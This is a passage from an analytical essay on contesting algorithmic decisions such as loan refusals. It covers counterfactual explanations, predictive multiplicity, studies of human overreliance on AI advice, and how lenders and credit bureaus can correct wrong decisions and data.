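The percentages use a lenient standard, under which an explanation counts as recourse-valid even if the person would have to guess which change to make. In another test, 13 models wrote directly to the person, and Arunkumar reran the decision with the changes they proposed. The advice worked in only 8% to 56% of cases. Of the possible public-housing refusals with several reasons, 86% would stand whatever the applicant did, because of facts such as immigration status. That figure weights every combination of facts equally, so it isn't the share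 of real applicants' refusals. Still, honest advice would sometimes be that nothing the person can do will help. Arunkumar didn't test whether the models give that advice.

The published loan formula is more flexible than a list of rules because a higher income can make up for more loans. But advice can still fail when one change causes another. Huang and Grote point out that counterfactuals often treat inputs as independent and don't explain how to bring about a change. If the applicant moves to another town for a job that pays 3,200, her years at her address go back to zero, so she scores 540 and the lender refuses her again.

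### What it means for a decision to be wrong

To contest a refusal, the applicant has to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it fits the lender's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. The term doesn't imply that the bank's aims are morally good.

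Nobody can observe future repayment, so the bank estimates its probability and sets a threshold, which determines how much risk of error it accepts. A decision is epistemically correct if it applies that threshold to the true probability for people with the applicant's features. This gives three versions of the decision:

- normatively correct: approve if y = 1
- epistemically correct: approve if p(x) > τ
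- actual: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay, x is her true features, p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with those features, and τ is the threshold. The bank has only x̃, the data on file, and p̂, its model's estimate. If 90 of every 100 people like her repay and the threshold is 80%, approving all 100 is epistemically correct, although ten approvals turn out to be normatively incorrect.

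Holding lenders to their own aims makes practical sense, because most disputes never reach a court and the applicant has to persuade the lender. But it leaves out complaints about the aims themselves, for example that the threshold is too strict or that the rule penalises renters. Freiesleben and colleagues set these aside on purpose. Within this limit, they distinguish four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest:

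| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Facts the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her features warrant | False data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone similar | A suspicious counterfactual or Anchor |
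| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar | A suspicious LIME weight |

### Errors somewhere nearby

Something odd in the explanation of a decision can suggest that the model made a mistake without showing that the decision itself was wrong. A model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German loan records refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for slightly more shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, and two such similar applications should get the same answer, so the model is probably wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be the approval, in which case the refusal was correct.

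They make the argument precise with an invented lender. A single number from 0 to 1 describes each applicant and equals that person's true chance of repaying. The lender should approve everyone at 0.5 or above, but its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

A lender refuses a loan to an applicant at 0.2, and a counterfactual shows that someone at 0.26 would get one. The lender should refuse both, so the error is approving the person at 0.26, even though the difference looks unfair. Near an applicant at 0.6, the model's estimate of the chance of repaying falls as the true chance rises. LIME would show this, but the model correctly approves everyone close to 0.6.

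Anchors, another explanation method, looks for conditions under which a model almost always gives the same decision. Here it could report that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. This conflicts with the correct rule, which is to refuse everyone below 0.5, but approving an applicant at 0.55 is still right.

The argument about Anchors is weaker than the other two, because the rule in this example doesn't cover the applicant at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover an applicant and the model's decision contradicted it, that decision would be wrong. But it would be hard to prove that the rule has no exceptions. For instance, heavy debts can outweigh a very high salary, which many people assume is enough for a loan. Similar applicants can also deserve different answers, as when one is 17 and the other 18.

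A model's error about someone similar is still a reason to look more closely at a decision, but a poor reason to reverse it, because nearly every model gets some cases wrong.

### False data and missing evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds for reversing a decision: false data, relevant facts that the model did not use, and disagreement among equally good models.

False data is the most straightforward ground for a challenge. If the applicant proves that the missed payment isn't hers, the lender's formula gives her 570, which supports approval. The lender could then object only by questioning the rule it uses for everyone else. The false entry has to affect the result, though. If her corrected score were 540, she would be entitled to an accurate record, but the lender could still refuse the loan.

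A model can also miss something important even when its data is accurate. The loan formula leaves out savings, as SCHUFA's new score does, so an applicant with a large bank balance could ask the lender to take it into account. A student whose work a detection program flags as cheating could show earlier drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. They rely on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should rest on all the evidence available.

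They also offer a proof that a perfect model with extra information makes no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, than a perfect model without it. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose 85% of a group would repay and the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 15 people in 100. New evidence then splits the group into two halves, with repayment rates of 95% and 75%. The lender now refuses the second half and is wrong about 40 people in 100 overall, most of whom would have repaid. The evidence may still save the lender money, since a high threshold makes sense if a default costs much more than a lost customer.

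In a dispute, an applicant will also submit only the evidence that helps her. The lender usually has no data on how much a new fact changes the odds of repayment, so she has to argue the point, and the result depends partly on how well she negotiates. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this difficulty and think lenders should be most open to new evidence when their model predicts poorly or its prediction for the applicant is uncertain.

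### When equally good models disagree

A lender that trains a model makes many choices, such as the type of model, its settings and the random seed. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give the same person different decisions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film Rashomon, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

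Suppose a machine-learning model refuses an applicant whose data are all true. The lender trains ten models by the same procedure, and all do equally well on test data. Four approve her and six refuse her. One of those decisions must be epistemically correct. If it is approval, six of the ten models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, four are. At least 40% are therefore wrong in either case. In general, where d is the correct decision and d̂ is the decision of a randomly drawn model,

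P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = approve), P(d̂ = refuse)}

and the estimate for this applicant is min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4.

This number estimates the smallest possible chance that a model drawn at random would be wrong about her, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the lender's model got it right, however many others would have approved her. The estimate also can't exceed 0.5, so disagreement alone never shows that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. If all ten models refuse her, the estimate is zero, but the refusal could still be wrong because they may all have learned the same mistake from the same past cases.

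The bound also assumes the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. If that model does better on recent applicants, the votes of the other nine should count for less. Whoever trains the models also has to choose them without looking at her file. Otherwise the lender could pick ten near-copies of its own model, or her lawyer could search through thousands for a few that approve her.

Ten models are too few for a precise answer. With four approvals out of ten, the share of all such models that would approve her could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Small samples also tend to understate disagreement. If all such models were split evenly, the smaller side in a sample of ten would average about 38% instead of 50%.

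Predictive multiplicity is therefore better evidence that a refusal was arbitrary than that it was mistaken, but arbitrariness is still a serious complaint. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that an applicant may have grounds to question a lender's objectivity if an equally accurate model would have approved her. How the lender should respond depends on the spread of the models' estimates. If they all lie close to the threshold, she is a borderline case. If they are far apart, the models have little information about people like her, and the lender should look for more evidence.

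In practice, the models may agree more often than the theory allows for. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data from RisCanvi, Catalonia's prison tool since 2009 for assessing whether inmates will reoffend. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, even though their weights varied a lot. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Earlier studies often found more disagreement. These models may have agreed more because each had to treat risk factors consistently and have similar error rates across groups.

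Even so, roughly 30% of the people could have pointed to two models that disagreed about them. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", because a person benefits without knowing that the other models exist. In the test, the policy wrongly labelled 28% of those who didn't reoffend, compared with 43% for a typical single model of the same kind. But it missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17% for the single model.

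The policy follows the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour, which suits decisions about prison better than decisions about loans. A lender that adopted it would approve more people who later default, and adding more models could increase the number of approvals but never reduce it.

Disagreement between models may matter less if an employee makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research generally hadn't tested whether such disagreement leads people to make different decisions.

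### Enough to start a review

The strength of the case against counterfactuals depends on how much evidence of error they must provide. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence good enough to overturn a decision from evidence good enough to trigger a review. They think an explanation makes a decision contestable if it shows "a serious possibility of error". By that standard, the German applicant who could have had a larger loan but not a smaller one should get a review, even if the refusal turns out to be right.

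They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. A job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he were white has grounds to complain about how the system treated him, regardless of how it treats similar people. So the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

Still, Huang and Grote find that even a relevant counterfactual often needs further evidence to support it. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. Even if a better test result would have got him an interview, to argue discrimination he would also have to show that his illness caused the poor result and had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to help show this, but another applicant with the same result might not.

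In a hypothetical case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that it wouldn't predict this if he weren't vegan. The link between veganism and fatigue makes sense in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But it doesn't fit Yaojun, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can use the explanation to challenge the prediction only if he knows enough about diet, iron and his illness to see the mistake.

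In another case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio and gave a limit she already met.

### Selective disclosure

Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so a deployer can choose the one that suits its own interests. The lender could mention the applicant's income and leave out the missed payment without telling her anything false. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from the philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

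Requiring an explanation to give the smallest change that would have reversed a decision could still leave out a person's grounds to contest it. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The software may count the extra year as the smaller change, but the effect of his race gives him grounds to contest the decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would instead require the explanation that best helps him understand the decision. Huang and Grote reply that he has a valid complaint even if race wasn't the main reason he was rejected.

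A deployer can't easily disclose everything. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Changing one characteristic at a time would miss this. With five protected characteristics and one alternative value for each, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

### Letting people ask "what if"

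Huang and Grote would let people test their suspicions by asking the model a limited number of what-if questions. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about his race, without waiting for the employer to raise either. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend letting people query the model, partly so that they can check whether corrected data would change the result. They argue that the GDPR may already give people this right, though the Court of Justice has not read it that broadly.

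In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a similar right that people could use before they hire a lawyer or go to court. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Of the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without access won 1 of 11.

As Stewart acknowledges, the gap is weak evidence of how access would affect everyone else, because people with strong cases may be more likely to sue and to get evidence. Stewart also coded the cases alone, and in borderline cases counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims. The measure of access therefore partly reflects how strong the case already was. Even with full access, plaintiffs lost six cases against online platforms because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from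 liability.

What-if answers can also let someone copy the model. If the lender kept its formula secret but returned an exact score for each question, five well-chosen questions would reveal the base and all four weights. More complex models take more questions, but *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, found that attackers need fewer when they get explanations as well as predictions. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that uses the closest counterfactuals to rebuild models made of decision trees, because each one shows where a refusal turns into an approval. A lender could reduce the risk by returning only "approve" or "refuse" for cases the applicant chooses.

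Answers may also reveal sensitive information about other people, and they help applicants game the system. Huang and Grote expect such gaming to benefit people who are already well off. Limiting the number of questions reduces these risks but makes people more likely to miss an answer they need. With a language-model agent, answering each question would also require running the agent many times.

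People may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows the details of her daily life but not which ones matter. They suggest that case workers could help, as they do in social services. A case worker who had seen similar disputes might have told Behm to ask about the personality test. Case workers would cost more than any of the software, and Huang and Grote leave open how much society should pay for them.

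If the refusal letter already lists the applicant's inputs and their sources, she needs to ask only one question about the stray missed payment, which is what the decision would be if the number of missed payments were zero. Someone who suspects discrimination might need to ask dozens of questions.

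## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A loan officer may have a chance to stop a refusal before it reaches the applicant. Lenders who keep an officer in the process tend to assume that a person can more easily overrule software when its decisions come with reasons, because bad reasons will be easy to notice. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on crowdworkers, students and doctors, and it holds less often than one would hope. An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help its reader spot a mistake.

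### Trust and warranted reliance

An officer who trusts the software accepts most of what it recommends. That reliance is warranted only if the officer accepts the right recommendations and rejects the wrong ones. Researchers usually use "overreliance" to mean accepting incorrect output or handing the AI a decision it shouldn't make, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

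Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and the officer accepts or reverses each one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All recommendations accepted | 64 | 80 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 68 |

With explanations, the officer accepts a quarter more recommendations, and a survey would probably find more trust in the software. But the officer makes the same number of correct decisions and accepts twice as many of the software's mistakes. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have made 80 correct decisions.

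Accuracy can mislead too. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones the officer accepts, and b the share of wrong ones, then

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose an officer decides 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer follows 70% of its correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. If explanations raised both rates by ten percentage points, correct decisions would rise from 68 to 74, although the officer would be no better at telling good recommendations from bad. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often looks helpful, so a study has to report separately what people do when the AI is wrong.

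Some studies can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found the improvement its title describes, but all the AI advice in the experiment was correct, so agreeing with it more often could only raise accuracy.

### Doctors and misleading advice

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the researchers deliberately used a biased model. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's output.

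| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't prove that explanations are useless here. But even a gain of 7.2 would leave about four points unrecovered. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. That is hard with images, because a highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the X-ray influenced the model's output, but not how.

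Experience partly protects doctors from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't apply to any real product, but they show how strong an influence an explanation would have to counteract.

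Explanations also add little when the AI is good. In a test with 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when the surgeons saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the test among the more reliable in its field.

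### Teams of people and AI

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined eight of these studies and noted that in each, the AI alone would have done better than the person with its help. To give people a fair chance to contribute, they chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Roughly 100 crowdworkers per condition either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test.

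On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and adding an explanation did not improve on that (88%). On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the loan officer's table. Book reviews were an exception. People easily spotted most of the AI's mistakes there, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this made participants wary.

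Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

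Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an explanation can't easily make up for a loan officer's limited knowledge of lending.

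These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, though, the gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI gave explanations.

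This apparent reversal is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. The studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. The gain is also measured against people working without AI, so it would also appear if people complied more with an AI that is usually right. Only 171 of the effect sizes come with a result for the AI alone.

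### Explanations in fluent prose

A heatmap is obviously technical, but a language model can write an explanation that sounds like it came from a thoughtful colleague. It can do this as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles measurably changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and much of the increase across the explanation groups seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations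 mainly slowed people down.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, hard enough that few could solve them unaided. The AI's answer was right for four and wrong for four, so accepting every answer would do no better than guessing. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether the AI's answer was right.

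| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's judgement of both right and wrong answers. But in their figures, people shown the summaries also did slightly better on both. Each group had only 25 people, who gave about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that one-sided arguments persuade people than that two-sided ones help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

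Participants rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They rated it helpful in 83% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it couldn't have been an account of how the first model reached its answer.

The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 people each answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was right on six. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. With an explanation by ChatGPT-5, they got 72.5%, more than the AI's own 60%. They accepted more of its right answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% versus 27.5%), so they weren't just agreeing with the AI more often. With short explanations by human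 experts, people got 55.5%.

The same team did not find this with visual puzzles, in which people picked the missing piece of a pattern. People who read an explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes on these puzzles. The numbers are imprecise because each group had 20 people, but the contrast is large enough to need a reason.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

A likely reason is that people can check a written argument about a written question line by line. If the explanation is that the passage rules out an option, the reader can look at the passage. A verbal description of a pattern of shapes is much harder to check against the shapes. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations seldom improve joint decisions because most of them don't help anyone verify the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) turns this into a measure of whether a justification helps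 people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

People defer more to software the harder its output is to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise, language-model explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues tested explanations on census data and short biographies, only showing similar past cases improved people's overall performance, while highlighting the important inputs didn't. Readers can compare a past case whose outcome is known with the one at hand.

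A loan officer who is told only that an applicant was "refused because of her credit history" has nothing to check. If the explanation is "One missed payment, reported by a card company for September 2024, matched on surname and address only", the officer can check it with one phone call.

The experiments have little bearing on the applicant's situation. Their participants judged reviews, scans and strangers' incomes, and generally knew no more about them than the software did, whereas the applicant knows whether she ever had that card. The discouraging results therefore apply more to the officer reading the explanation than to her, and they don't justify leaving reasons out of refusal letters.

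### Other ways to catch mistakes

If explanations often don't help the officer, the lender could instead show how likely the AI's answer is to be right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a confidence score did as well as any explanation, though they first had to adjust the network's raw scores, which didn't match how often it was right. An earlier experiment by Marusich and others found that information about uncertainty improved decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores made people's trust more sensible but didn't make their decisions more accurate, since people still couldn't tell which of several equally confident answers was wrong.

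Cohen and colleagues also got mixed results. On visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, the most of any group, although the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. On the LSAT, probabilities didn't help. A confidence score also describes only the model's certainty, not whether its data are correct. The loan formula subtracts 60 points for one missed payment even if the payment was recorded as missed by mistake.

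The scores may be more useful for choosing between the AI's answer and the person's. Cohen and colleagues applied a rule to the answers of people who had seen probabilities on the visual puzzles. The rule used the AI's answer whenever its first choice scored well above its second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. They calculated this after the fact, and nobody has shown that the rule would work as well on new people and puzzles.

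Another idea is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that this reduces overreliance but doesn't make people better at judging when to rely on the AI, presumably because they also reject more of its good advice. In a further study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but didn't improve their accuracy. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better to defer to it. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less often they switched.

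The closest thing to a second opinion in these studies is an AI that Bansal and colleagues tested in 2020, which also highlighted the evidence for its runner-up answer when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. For a lender, a second opinion would need different information as well as a different reader, because two officers with the same file would both see the stray missed payment.

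### Explained court rulings

An explanation can also affect whether the person subject to a decision tries to get it changed. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

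On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Most of the effect on trust was associated with feeling respected by the court.

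Whether fewer appeals are good depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 100 people lose in court, ten of them wrongly, and 60% of each group would appeal. An explanation that helps people judge their own case should discourage many of the other 90 from appealing and encourage the ten. An explanation that only makes people feel better about losing might cut appeals to 45% in both groups, and one or two of the people with a good case would give up. Total appeals would fall either way, so to tell these effects apart, researchers would have to put an error in some of the imagined rulings and see whether explanations made people more likely to appeal those. The press release reports no such comparison, and people may not act in a real case as they say they would in an imagined one.

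The explanations may have reduced the intention to appeal by soothing people. A general account of how the AI worked reduced it almost as much as an account of the particular recommendation did, although a general account gives a litigant very little to use in an appeal.

Courts owe reasons to people who lose, even if no error comes to light. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people saw a smaller fairness gap between AI and human judges when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret and when there was a hearing. Unlike a letter of explanation, a hearing lets the person correct the facts.

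Companies should be more careful with such findings than courts. Openness doesn't reliably prevent complaints, as those about SCHUFA's published score show. But a lender that chose its refusal letter by how few complaints it drew would end up with the most reassuring letter rather than the most informative one. It would do better to send each version to some of the applicants, review a sample of all refusals to find the wrong ones, and count how many of those each version led people to challenge.

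### Track record or explanation

If explanations are so poor at exposing errors, one could argue that people should rely on a model because experts have tested it, without anyone needing to understand it. Huang and Grote set out this view in their account of what justifies using a model. Developers test the model on cases they held back from training. If there are enough of these cases and future ones resemble them, the results are a good guide to how the model will perform, however opaque it is. The burden of proving that the model is reliable also falls on the right people, its developers and deployers. The public can't be expected to run statistical tests, but it is entitled to know that someone competent has done so.

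Testing seems clearly better than explanation for deciding whether to use a model, and Jabbour's experiment supports this view. Most clinicians who saw a few patients and some annotated X-rays didn't find the model's bias. Someone who compared the model's accuracy across groups of patients would have a fair chance of finding it.

A track record also has gaps. Huang and Grote note that models that do very well in testing can fail in use, because the world has changed or because the model relied on a coincidence in the data. An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. If a lender's model is wrong about 500 of 10,000 applicants, it is 95% accurate, but if 400 of those errors fall among the 800 applicants who moved house recently, it is wrong about half of that group. Lenders also have a problem that hospitals mostly don't, because they learn whether the people they approved repay,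 but never whether the people they refused would have. Their record therefore has the least evidence about refusals, which are the decisions people complain about.

Better testing could narrow these gaps, but it wouldn't show the applicant whether the decision about her was right. A 95% success rate is a reasonable basis for expecting that it was, as long as nobody knows anything unusual about her case. Once it emerges that the bureau matched the missed payment to her on surname and address alone, the relevant figure is how often such matches are wrong. If the lender checks 50 of them and finds 20 mistakes, it can't defend the decision by citing its overall accuracy. And if the card company confirms that the debt is another person's, no track record matters, because the lender's own formula gives her 570.

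## Correcting a wrong decision and the system behind it

Once the card company confirms that the missed payment belongs to someone else, the lender can reverse the refusal. But the false entry is still in the bureau's file, the lender may have refused other people for the same reason, its rule still counts badly matched payments, and the applicant may have lost money. A full correction therefore has to address five things: the decision, the data, the other people affected, the rule or model, and the harm already done.

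### Reversing the decision

The lender recalculates the score without the missed payment, gets 570 and approves the loan. It should offer the terms that applied on 4 May, because interest rates may have risen since. If the applicant has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, a late approval may be of little use, and she will need compensation instead.

Sometimes a decision can't be reversed, because an employer has given the job to someone else or a surgeon has transplanted the kidney. The organisation can then offer only money or priority next time. A decision is also difficult to reverse when results depend on each other, as with the Houston teachers' scores.

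### What makes a human review real

Reviewers need the authority to overturn a decision. A reviewer who can only recommend a change, or whose manager treats every reversal as a mistake, has little reason to disagree with the software. Reviewers also need time. Someone who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is not enough time to call a card company.

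Reviewers need access to new evidence too, because rereading the applicant's file won't reveal the error. They must be able to accept her bank statements, question the bureau and request documents she can't get herself.

The share of decisions that reviewers reverse is a useful check on their work, but it is easy to misread. If they reverse none in 5,000 reviews, they are probably approving decisions without examining them. A high rate could mean that they are careful, that the original decisions are poor, or that only people with strong cases complain. To measure how careful they are, the lender can mix 20 refusals it knows to be wrong into their normal work. Reviewers who are doing their job should catch most of these, say 18 rather than three.

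A reversal rate can leave out a lot, as figures from American health insurance show. KFF, a health research organisation, reported that Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover mostly older people, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they appealed. The reversed refusals were less than 10% of all refusals, and the figures don't show how many of the others were wrong. They also mix decisions by people with decisions by software.

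Between 2013 and 2015, the MiDAS system at Michigan's unemployment agency accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. The agency later rechecked 22,427 accusations that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Because the agency rechecked these cases itself, this error rate doesn't depend on who chose to appeal.

### Fixing the data at its source

If the lender deletes the missed payment only from its own copy, the error may return the next time the lender requests the bureau's file, and other lenders will keep refusing the applicant. The bureau has to correct both its file and the way it matched the payment, or the card company's next report may put the entry back. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the bureau must also report the correction to the companies that received the false data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so it needs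 a record of who received the data.

In practice, the affected person often has to pursue the correction. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) describes a woman in Berlin with a negative SCHUFA entry reported by a mobile phone company with which she had no contract. SCHUFA told her it bases entries on such reports, and neither the phone company nor its debt collector answered her questions. The federation wants bureaus to hold evidence for their entries and to tell people as soon as a company reports a payment problem. Such a notice would have let the loan applicant dispute the stray payment before she applied. About a quarter of the responses to the federation's call for experiences with credit scoring concerned wrong data, though the respondents weren't a representative sample.

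In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their credit reports for errors. About 26% of them found an error that might matter, 21% got a bureau to change their report after a dispute, and 13% saw a credit score change. So most people who found a possible error got at least some correction, but they had help that ordinary applicants don't get.

Sometimes the company that reported a debt has closed or lost its records, and nobody can prove the entry right or wrong. American law usually gives a credit bureau 30 days to investigate a dispute, and requires it to delete or correct an entry it can't verify.

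### Finding everyone affected by the same fault

The bureau matched the stray payment on surname and address alone, and has presumably done the same to other people. Removing one false missed payment adds 60 points, so the lender must approve every affected applicant it refused with a score from 490 to 549. In general, a correction worth g points changes the result for people with

threshold − g ≤ score < threshold

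Someone with two false missed payments gains 120 points, so for those people the range starts at 430.

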